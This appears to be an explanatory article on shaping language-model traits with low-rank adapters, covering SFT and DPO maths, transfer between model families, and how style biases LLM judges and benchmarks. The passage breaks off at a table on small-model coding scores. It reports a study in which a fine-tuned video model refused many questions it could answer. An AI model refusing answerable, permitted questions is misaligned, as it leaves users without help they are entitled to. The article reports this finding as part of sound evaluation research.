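# Shaping model behaviour with low-rank adapters: what supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation change, and what carries over between model families

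## Behavioural traits, model families and the three training tools

Language models pick up habits in training, such as how readily they hedge, how warmly they address the user, and whether they contradict someone who is mistaken. Anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) can change these habits afterwards. The usual way to do this with little computation is to train a low-rank adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged. Researchers train adapters on example answers, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or on pairs of a better and a worse answer, most often by direct preference optimisation (DPO). They understand how to do this well, but know much less about what it changes in a model and whether a result found on one company's models holds for another's.

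Counting a model's hedges does not show whether training it to admit uncertainty has worked as intended. Suppose a developer collects a thousand questions, has a larger model write a cautious answer to each, and trains an adapter on these answers. The adapted model then writes "I'm not certain, but" much more often. It may now hedge only when its answer is shaky, as the developer wanted. But it may instead open every answer with the phrase, or hedge in the right places and get more of the answers wrong.

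In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its key referent removed, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. The models hedged more often when wrong than when right (24.7% against 11.1%), but their wording separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of only 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

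Training a model to show a trait can also weaken its other abilities or make it apply the trait too widely. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) used 1,085 teacher-written examples to try to instil several habits, including acknowledging uncertainty. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned the phrases of doubt and self-correction, but its pass rate on a standard coding test fell from 36.0% to 28.0%. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) describes a model that was trained to refuse questions about video that it could not answer, but also refused many that it could. Only 55.7% of its 1,123 refusals were for unanswerable questions, compared with 69.7% of the same model's refusals before tuning.

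### Trait, style and content quality

A behavioural trait here is a tendency that shows across many tasks. Sadasivan adds that it should be independent of accuracy on any one task. For example, two models can pass the same share of coding problems while only one checks its work and flags its doubts. Style is an answer's openers, hedging phrases, tone, length and layout. Content quality is whether the answer is correct and complete and does the task, whatever its tone. An off-target shift is any change that the training was not meant to produce, such as the lost coding score above.

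Trait and style are easy to confuse when a model expresses uncertainty, because the trait shows up as phrases. A model has the trait if the certainty of its wording matches its confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) measure this match in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They ask a model the same question repeatedly and take its confidence in an assertion to be the share of sampled answers that do not contradict it. They then rate how certain the wording sounds, using a scale from psycholinguistics on which "likely", for instance, stands for a probability between 0.55 and 0.70. An answer's score is one minus the gap between the model's confidence and the certainty of its wording. They average the scores over bands of confidence, so a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5.

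Three instruction-tuned models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training, so their wording was nearly uninformative. After fine-tuning on answers with the hedge within the sentence, they scored between 0.71 and 0.79. For the largest of them, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, accuracy on the question set used for training fell from 23.6% to 21.9%. Fine-tuning appears to have changed the trait with a small loss of accuracy.

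The score compares wording with the model's own consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong name ten times out of ten is perfectly faithful when it calls the answer certain. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) instead compares wording with whether the answers are correct. It tests whether answers worded at 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time (calibration), and whether right answers sound more certain than wrong ones (discriminability). A developer who wants a model to "admit uncertainty" has to choose between these meanings before judging whether training has succeeded.

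Warmth and humour differ from hedging and disagreeing with the user because they consist mostly of manner. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained models into personas such as caring, sarcastic or poetic. The paper shows several of them responding to a question about where to buy steroids, and all of them refuse, each in its own voice. It describes this as a change of "manner over content". A fair test of warmth therefore has to check whether the manner persists across topics and under pressure, while a fair test of hedging or disagreement has to check whether the behaviour appears when it should and only then.

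### Model families and starting points

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture and a pretraining lineage. The families that recur in this literature are Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google), Mistral (Mistral AI) and OLMo (the Allen Institute for AI). Researchers count families differently. Sadasivan lists Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 as two families, but under this definition they are two generations of one family. Eikema and colleagues used two sizes of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, a model that Meta pretrained as Llama 3.1 and the Allen Institute then tuned to follow instructions. Their result therefore covers two pretraining lineages, but the Allen Institute did the later training for all the models. Such details affect how much weight a result deserves for having held in three models.

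The model that training started from is also worth checking. A pretrained model has learned only to continue text, and may follow a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on conversations, and often then on preferences, so it answers as an assistant. Most trait studies start from released instruction-tuned models, but these differ in which training stages they have been through. Eikema and colleagues, for example, used checkpoints from directly after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

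An instruction-tuned model already has default behaviour before an adapter changes it, and this default differs at least slightly between families. Comparing only the finished models would mix the adapter's effect with these existing differences, so *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) records every measure of flattery as a shift from the same model before training. Fine-tuning itself can still cause such a shift, even without the target trait in the data. A matched control, trained in the same way on data without that trait, helps to rule this out.

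### Supervised fine-tuning

In SFT the model receives a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to that answer, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise. With the sign turned round it becomes a loss to minimise:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

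Here $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.61 if the probability was 0.01. The loss usually excludes the prompt's tokens. Zhao and colleagues, for example, compute it only on the response.

The formula weights every token equally. In the developer's thousand answers, the tokens of "I'm not certain, but" count as much as the date or dosage that follows. Because that opener recurs in every answer while the facts change, the loss may favour style. The formula also includes no examples of what to avoid. If the training data consists of cautious answers to hard questions, nothing in it labels a needlessly cautious answer to an easy question as a mistake. No term in the formula keeps the model near its starting point, so only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far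 it drifts.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO adds both missing pieces, a bad example and an anchor. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler route to what reinforcement learning from human feedback does. That older method first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well with it. DPO works on the pairs directly. Each prompt $x$ comes with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and the loss for one pair is

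$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the original recipe the frozen copy is a model that has already been through SFT. Each log-ratio records how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference holds the model back, and 0.1 is a common choice; both Maiya and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use it.

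Suppose that after some training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 (it is about 7.4 times as probable as at the start) and the rejected answer has −3 (about a twentieth as probable). The difference is 5, and multiplying by 0.1 gives a margin of 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, the loss is about 0.474. At the start, both log-ratios and the margin were zero, so the loss was $\log 2$, about 0.693.

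Each gradient update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The gradient is scaled by $\beta$ times a weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already separates well contribute less. For this pair, the weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to about 0.38.

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin ($\beta = 0.1$) | Loss | Gradient weight |
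|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.62 |

In the third row, the chosen answer has become *less* probable than it was, yet the loss is the same as in the row above, because the formula uses only the difference between the log-ratios. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The probability they lose goes to answers that appear in no pair. Maiya and colleagues add an SFT term on the chosen answers, at a tenth of full strength. They give better generalisation as the reason, but the term also works directly against the fall in the chosen answers' probability.

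A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference because a pair's gradient weight shrinks faster as its log-ratios move apart. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a margin of 2.5 and a gradient weight of only 0.08. That weight is about 85% below its starting value, compared with a drop of about a quarter with $\beta$ at 0.1.

### Low-rank adapters

Both losses leave open which weights the training may change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, and each customised model is then as large as the original. Hu and colleagues proposed freezing the original weights and learning only a compact correction. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

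$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training begins with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product is therefore zero, and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction, and dividing it by $r$ spares the developer from retuning everything when the rank changes.

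For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 64, $B$ and $A$ hold 262,144 each, which together is about 3% of the full count. At rank 16 the share is below 1%. The rank also limits how complex the correction can be, since a rank-64 adapter can shift the matrix's output along at most 64 independent directions out of 4,096. Maiya and colleagues use rank 64 with $\alpha$ at 128, and Zhao and colleagues use rank 16 with $\alpha$ at 32, so the scaling factor is 2 in both.

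Trait research uses adapters because they need much less storage than full copies of a model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank-4 adapters on two kinds of matrix. The base model and a hundred such adapters take about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes. A laboratory that wants 11 personas in each of three models can train 33 adapters rather than 33 full copies.

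All these models are transformers, which stack many similar layers. Each layer has two parts with large weight matrices. The attention part draws information from earlier tokens and has four matrices, called query, key, value and output. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's position separately and, in current models, typically has three, called gate, up and down. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. Zhao and colleagues adapt all seven, in line with later evidence. Schulman (2025) found in *LoRA Without Regret* that attention-only adapters did worse even when given a higher rank to match the number of parameters. The choice of matrices may therefore matter when training fails to produce a trait, and several of Sadasivan's adapters were attention-only.

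An adapter file contains only $A$ and $B$ for each adapted matrix, so it is useless without its base model. In a model whose matrices have other dimensions, the sum $W + BA$ is undefined. Matching dimensions aren't enough, because training fits the correction to one particular set of frozen weights, and its inputs are that model's internal activations. The thousandth coordinate of an activation need not represent the same thing in two separately pretrained models, so a correction that makes one more cautious would have a nearly arbitrary effect on the other.

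### Where the training answers come from

Researchers usually have one model, the teacher, generate training answers rather than write them by hand, and then train another model, the student, on the result. Maiya and colleagues first write a "constitution" for each persona, about ten first-person statements such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, receives the constitution as a standing instruction and answers a large set of prompts in character. The student answers the same prompts without any instruction. The teacher's answers become the chosen ones and the student's become the rejected ones. DPO then trains the student on these pairs to answer in character without being instructed to.

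This is convenient because the rejected answers take almost no effort to produce and show exactly the behaviour that the student should unlearn. But because different models write the chosen and rejected answers, the answers differ in more than the trait. If GLM writes longer answers than Llama or uses more headings, then length and headings distinguish chosen from rejected answers as reliably as warmth does, and the DPO loss rewards all three equally.

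Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by using one outside model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write both the chosen and the rejected replies. They wanted models that answer opinion questions as a given demographic group would, so they turned survey questions into chat messages and used GPT-OSS-120B to write a reply arguing for each survey option. The chosen reply argues for the option the group picked most often, and the rejected reply argues for one of the others. An LLM judge, a language model used to score or sort another model's answers, removed replies that refused or hedged. The Democratic and Republican adapters use the same questions with the chosen and rejected replies swapped, so GPT-OSS-120B's own style should largely cancel out when the two are compared.

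A student can also supply its own chosen answers. Eikema and colleagues sample ten responses per question from the model they will train, measure how much the responses agree, and add a hedge to each that reflects the level of agreement. In one version, Mistral 12B rewrites the sentence to include the hedge. In the other, a fixed phrase such as "It is likely" follows the answer. The factual claims still come from the student, which is probably why its accuracy changed so little.

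This also fixes a flaw in the imagined developer's plan. A larger teacher hedges on questions the teacher can't answer, so a small student that copies it learns to hedge on those questions instead of the ones the student can't answer. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) addresses the same problem. It samples several answers from the student to estimate how well the student knows each item, scales the strength of training accordingly, and teaches it to answer "I don't know" for items it doesn't know.

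### Five meanings of "transfer"

If the developer's adapter works on Llama, whether the result transfers depends on what "transfer" means. The literature uses the word for at least five claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The developer might repeat the procedure on Qwen and Gemma, training a new adapter for each. If the trait appears each time, the recipe has transferred, although nothing has passed from one trained model to another. Maiya and colleagues ran their recipe on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Most claims that a training method "generalises across models" are about this kind of transfer.

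Text written by one family may also change the behaviour of another. Here the training data carry the trait, so it matters which model wrote the answers and which model was trained on them. The two claims are often made together. In the same experiments, GLM wrote the chosen answers for all three students, so the successes show only that the recipe can work in different families when GLM is the teacher. They do not show whether a teacher from the student's own family would do better or worse.

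Another claim is that the finished adapter itself, the file with its $A$ and $B$ matrices, transfers. This means that someone can attach it to another model, perhaps after some conversion, and get the trait with little or no new training. For separately pretrained models, this is by far the most demanding of the five claims, for the reasons given above.

A trait can also carry from one domain to another within a single model. Eikema and colleagues trained OLMo 2 13B on questions from one trivia collection. The model scored 0.78 for faithful hedging on that collection and 0.76 and 0.77 on two others. All three sets consist of short factual questions, and Eikema and colleagues say that the new ones are not strictly out of domain. The developer would presumably also like the caution to appear in medical advice and code review, which differ more from the training questions. Carry-over can also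 be unwelcome. Zhao and colleagues trained models on political and social opinions, then tested whether the models responded differently to people describing a personal quarrel.

Finally, a result may not carry over between adapters and full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Schulman found that adapters match full fine-tuning on small to medium-sized datasets, but that comparison used loss on held-out text, and two models with equal loss can still behave differently. Eikema and colleagues do not mention adapters when they describe their fine-tuning, so a developer who wants to repeat their result with a rank-64 adapter is relying on it carrying over to adapters.

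## How a change of style can be scored as a change of behaviour

Every claim that a trait transfers rests on a score, such as a questionnaire result, a rating from an LLM judge or the share of exam questions a model gets right. Each of these scores can change when only the wording of the answers is different. Researchers encountered this problem in 2023, before most of the work on traits, when small open models began to sound like ChatGPT.

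### Imitation and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether a weak model can acquire a strong one's abilities by training on its answers. They fine-tuned three models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations users posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

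But on Natural Questions, a set of questions about Wikipedia facts, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 before the training to 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The trained model's style, however, came close to matching ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before the training and 81% after it, compared with 83% for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

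Some of the drop on Natural Questions may be an effect of style. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in paragraphs can lose marks on questions it can still answer correctly. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data conflicts with the benchmarks in this way. But broad imitation also brought no gain on exam questions or programming, so the raters' judgement that the model was nearly on par with ChatGPT was clearly misleading. Narrow training worked much better on Natural Questions, where the same LLaMA scored 27 after fine-tuning on 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT.

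Zhou, Liu and colleagues published *LIMA* (2023) in the same month and drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar evidence. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. They explained this result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If they are right, an adapter trained on a thousand cautious answers should mostly teach the model a cautious style.

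Human preference is weak evidence for this hypothesis, because the imitation study had shown that style can strongly influence what people prefer. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such results show only that superficial methods can achieve some degree of alignment, not how much of alignment is superficial. Other critics pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps rising long after the first thousand examples.

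Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, traced the dispute to undefined words such as "knowledge" and replaced them with a quantity:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The measure is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches score $\delta$ on task $T$ when it can use a model's weights $\theta$. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers built programs containing compressed training data, adapter weights or prompts, and took the shortest that worked as an upper bound. The tasks covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, and for some of them 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Models that had only been pretrained could also perform strongly, but typically needed programs of megabytes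 or gigabytes. Post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude.

The 2026 results therefore support one part of the hypothesis, that adapting a model can take very little information. They don't show that adaptation changes only format, because the mathematics task is scored on correct answers. An adapter's small size doesn't confine it to style either. A rank-64 adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes up about one megabyte at 16 bits per number, seven times the length of that program. Measurement is needed to tell whether a particular adapter changed more than style.

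### Personality questionnaires

Many trait studies use the Big Five from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model rates how well statements about a person describe it. This takes little effort and gives scores that look comparable with human ones, but the questionnaire measures only how the model describes itself.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, checked such self-descriptions against behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models. They adapted psychology tasks to measure risk-taking, stereotyping, two kinds of honesty and sycophancy (giving way to the user's opinion). In the sycophancy task, the model answers a moral dilemma, sees it again with a user's opposing view, and is scored on whether it switches. Only about 24% of the links between questionnaire traits and behaviours were statistically significant.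 Of these, 52% matched the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, at 82%.

A model can have stable traits without sharing the human pattern, so a failure to match it proves little by itself. The second experiment bears more directly on training. Han and colleagues prompted the models to be agreeable, then tested whether they could tell from questionnaire answers or behaviour which models had received the prompt. Self-reported agreeableness clearly distinguished them, with a regression coefficient of 3.95. For sycophancy the coefficient was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, and it stayed between −0.05 and 0.32 across three ways of writing the persona. An adapter might change behaviour more than these prompts did, but a study that reports only questionnaire scores can't show that.

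Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, fine-tuned Gemma and Llama models and GPT-3.5 on essays by people with known Big Five profiles. For the open models they used rank-8 adapters with SFT, DPO and ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. Training reduced the variation in questionnaire answers by roughly 15% to 33%. But when they classed each trait as high or low, which gives 32 possible profiles, no model in the main comparison reproduced more than three, and Gemma 7B had already reproduced three before training.

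Rajput and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't acquired the personalities, and that successes on single traits overstate what training achieves. But their test is strict. A model that is right about each trait 62% of the time, with independent errors, would match all five in only 9% of cases, or about three in 32. The result is therefore compatible with a slight effect on each trait, but with 32 cases and one training run per setting, it can't distinguish that from no effect. It does show that a model can answer a questionnaire more consistently without coming closer to the intended profile.

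One alternative is to infer traits from the choices a model makes, as Maiya and colleagues do with revealed preferences. Another is to have an LLM judge read the model's ordinary answers. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) does this and treats the scores as estimates of perceived personality rather than direct measurements. This caution is sensible because readers, whether human or machine, perceive traits largely through style.

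### What LLM judges reward

Researchers also use LLM judges to check that answers remain good after trait training, where a bias towards style does more harm. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini score the overall quality of one model's answers and several altered versions of them. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an irritating, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. If a developer trained a sarcastic persona and used this judge to check content quality, the score would fall sharply even if every fact were unchanged.

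Length has a large effect too. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 articles, and the longer one won about 74% of decided pairs, although the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer. A longer summary may contain more, however. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) separated length from content by expanding answers to about 2.8 times their length so that a fair judge should still call a tie. Other pairs presented identical content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points). The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer, so zero means no bias.

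| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five judges correctly preferred the longer answer in at least 88% of cases where the shorter one was a truncated copy of it. They can therefore recognise completeness, but some also reward padding. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

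People share some of these preferences, so agreement with human raters doesn't show that a judge is unbiased. In spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a length preference of 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for humans. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, when a judge picked a winner in a pair that human annotators had called a tie, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The bias again depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini favoured length 11.3 points more than humans did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured it 1.9 points less.

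Judges' bias against hedging is the most awkward one for a developer training a model to admit uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) inserted phrases of doubt or emphasis into the worse of two answers. Judges then picked the better answer more often, which means they had marked the altered one down. Emphasis had a small effect and doubt a larger one, raising Llama 3 8B's accuracy as a judge by 17.1%, though stronger judges were less affected. A judge with this bias would penalise a model that had learned to hedge only where it should.

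### Correcting for style

Some leaderboards now estimate how much style contributes to a model's success and remove that contribution. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression, which gives each model a strength and predicts the winner from the difference in strengths. Arena, which runs the site, describes adding four terms to the regression, for differences in length and in the number of headers, bold elements and lists. When LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this control, the ranking changed.

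Using length alone, the regression for two models is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})} = \theta + \gamma d$$

where $d$ is how much longer the first model's answer is, $\gamma$ is the value of extra length and $\theta$ is the difference in strength. Suppose the developer's judge compares the adapted model with the original on 1,000 prompts, with these invented results:

| Extra length of adapted answer | Comparisons | Wins for adapted model | Win rate | Log-odds |
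|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 96 | 48% | −0.08 |
| 100 tokens | 400 | 240 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 200 tokens | 400 | 284 | 71% | 0.90 |

The adapted model wins 620 comparisons, or 62%, but its whole advantage is associated with length. Each additional 100 tokens adds about 0.49 to the log-odds of winning, and at equal length $\theta$ is −0.08, a win rate of 48%. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies the same idea to a benchmark with an automatic judge, predicting each preference as if both answers were equally long. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

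The correction can remove too much. If the adapted answers are longer because they include a warning that the original answers left out, the regression attributes the benefit of the warning to length. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Arena acknowledges that this analysis is observational and that positive tone and answer quality may be correlated. The problem is worse for traits, because controlling for positive tone in a study of warmth would remove much of the warmth itself. This kind of correction therefore suits the check on content quality better than the measurement of the trait.

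### Multiple-choice tests

Benchmarks with fixed answers don't need a judge. The most common in this literature is MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) describes the usual procedure, called log-likelihood scoring. The evaluator counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model doesn't write any text.

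The score depends only on which of the four options has the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the correct option B a probability of 0.60 and the next best option 0.20. After training on cautious answers, it gives 0.90 to "I", the start of "I'm not certain", leaving 0.06 for B and 0.02 for the runner-up. B still leads, so the score is unchanged. In use, though, the model may now write a paragraph of doubts and never choose an option. A written solution also depends on hundreds of tokens in sequence, any of which can be wrong, while this test measures a single step. The loss in Sadasivan's smallest model appeared on a coding test, where the model had to write out its solutions.

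An unchanged MMLU score is therefore evidence that the model can still pick out the right option, but it is little evidence about whether the model's written answers remain correct and complete. Scoring written answers by exact match can reject correct answers because of their wording, as Natural Questions showed. A fair test gives the model enough room to finish and accepts a correct answer however it is worded.

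### Prompting, adapters and steering compared

In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, adapters and activation steering as ways of giving Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B each of the Big Five traits. For prompting, they showed the model examples of all five traits and then asked for one. They trained rank-64 adapters on answers high in the target trait. For activation steering, which they tried fully only on Gemma, they took the average difference between the model's internal activations on high-trait and low-trait text and added it while the model wrote. They had the models write out their MMLU answers and used GPT-4.1 Mini to extract the final choice.

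A classifier scored how strongly the trait appeared, from 0 to 1. The table shows changes from each method's own baseline, averaged over the five traits. GAIA is a set of practical tasks for AI assistants.

| Model and method | Trait score | MMLU accuracy | GAIA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, prompting | +0.69 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B, adapter | +0.74 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B, steering | +0.39 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
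| Llama 3 8B, prompting | +0.65 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, adapter | +0.75 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

Handa and colleagues conclude that adapters induce traits most strongly but degrade task performance, while prompting degrades it little. The averages support the first claim in both families, but the second only for Gemma on GAIA. On MMLU, adapters lowered Gemma's score about as much as prompting did, and on Llama they did slightly better than prompting on both benchmarks. Steering induced the trait least and lowered MMLU scores by far the most. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that the effect of steering depended heavily on context, and judged fine-tuning more reliable for broad changes.

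These results come from single runs on two models, and the effects behind the averages vary widely between adapters. On Gemma, the extraversion adapter did not lower the MMLU score, while the neuroticism adapter lowered it by 15 points. On a test of social stereotyping, the Gemma adapters' effects ranged from −14.3 to +22.3, and these opposite shifts largely cancel when averaged.

High trait scores may also partly reflect resemblance to the training answers, because the classifier and its test questions came from the same earlier project as the adapters' training data. Handa and colleagues mention that adapters can also make models use emojis, and take this as evidence that training does more than copy a text style. But emojis are part of style, and a classifier could easily respond to them.

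A drop in accuracy can also be part of the trait itself. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that making models less conscientious lowered their scores on MMLU and on tests of truthfulness and sycophancy. A model should make more mistakes if it has become careless, but not if it has only learned to sound careless.

### Checks for a trait study

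For the developer with a thousand cautious answers, a convincing evaluation would start with new prompts that differ from the training questions in domain and format. Some should be easy questions that the model should answer without hedging. The prompts should also come from a different source. Zhou and colleagues had separate groups write the training and test prompts for LIMA, but they acknowledge that the groups shared some assumptions because they had been in contact.

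The score for content has to be independent of tone, which is easiest when the questions have known answers. If the answers can only be scored by a judge, the judge should rate correctness separately. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating each quality separately made LLM judges noticeably better at assessing factual accuracy but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings.

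A matched control would use the same training questions and the same teacher, but the answers would not include the added caution. Rajput and colleagues compared their trained models with untrained ones, so fine-tuning on any essays could have made the questionnaire answers steadier. Training on the same essays with shuffled personality labels would show whether the effect depends on the labels.

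Biases differ so much between judges that a result should hold for at least two judges from different families, each shown every pair in both orders. When Soumik combined this order swapping with step-by-step reasoning and separate ratings for each criterion, the best judge agreed with human labels only 71% of the time. The evaluation judges should also be different from any model that selected the training data, because otherwise a higher score may only show that the student has learned that model's preferences. *FATE-5* (2026), which trains personality adapters with DPO on Llama, Gemma and OLMo, uses different models for selection and evaluation.

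Human raters remain necessary for traits such as warmth, which depend partly on how people receive them. Raters should not know which model wrote which answer, and they need either expertise or time to check facts. The crowd workers in the imitation study had neither. Raters must also compare enough pairs. Soumik's two annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on 30 pairs, against 73% to 97% for four of the judges. With 30 pairs the margin of error is about 18 points, so the lowest of those judges may not differ from people. With 300 pairs it would be about 6 points. Small samples are also a risk for automatic scores. Sadasivan, for example, reported gains from disposition training and later withdrew them.

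## Small models: trait training checked against task performance

A language model of one or two billion parameters can run on a phone, often with nobody reviewing its answers, so developers have good reason to want it to check its own work. Sadasivan tried to train that habit and several others into small models, and drafted a paper around two large gains. A second round of checks reversed both gains before the draft came out. The study Sadasivan published in April 2026 therefore reports a failure, but it is useful because Sadasivan measured both the models' behaviour and how well they still did the task.

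### Seven habits and four teacher stages

Sadasivan calls the habits dispositions and lists seven: eager, deliberate, adversarial, curious, self-improving, humble and persistent. An adversarial model looks for mistakes in its own answer, and a humble one hedges when warranted. Sadasivan kept four of the seven for the cooking experiments, where "deliberate" means explaining as a good teacher would and "persistent" means covering everything the question needs.

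Each training example went through four stages. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 supplied warmth and personality, Z.ai's GLM-5 added rigour, and MiniMax M2.7 contributed criticism. GLM-5 then wrote a final answer in a set format, with statements of doubt. All three models have permissive licences, and no text from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models entered the training data. Because GLM-5 wrote every final answer to the same specification, the answers looked alike, with warm openers, headers and a teaching tone.

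Sadasivan trained the first student, Qwen3-0.6B, on 1,085 of these examples. The study's text describes an adapter on the attention matrices alone, but its summary table lists one on all matrices. The discrepancy could matter because Schulman found attention-only adapters weaker.

### Two gains that vanished on rescoring

The coding test, HumanEval, has 164 short programming problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. The first evaluation limited each answer to 512 tokens. Sadasivan then raised the limit to 1,024.

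| Output limit | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 14.6% | 29.9% | +15.3 |
| 1,024 tokens | 36.0% | 28.0% | −8.0 |

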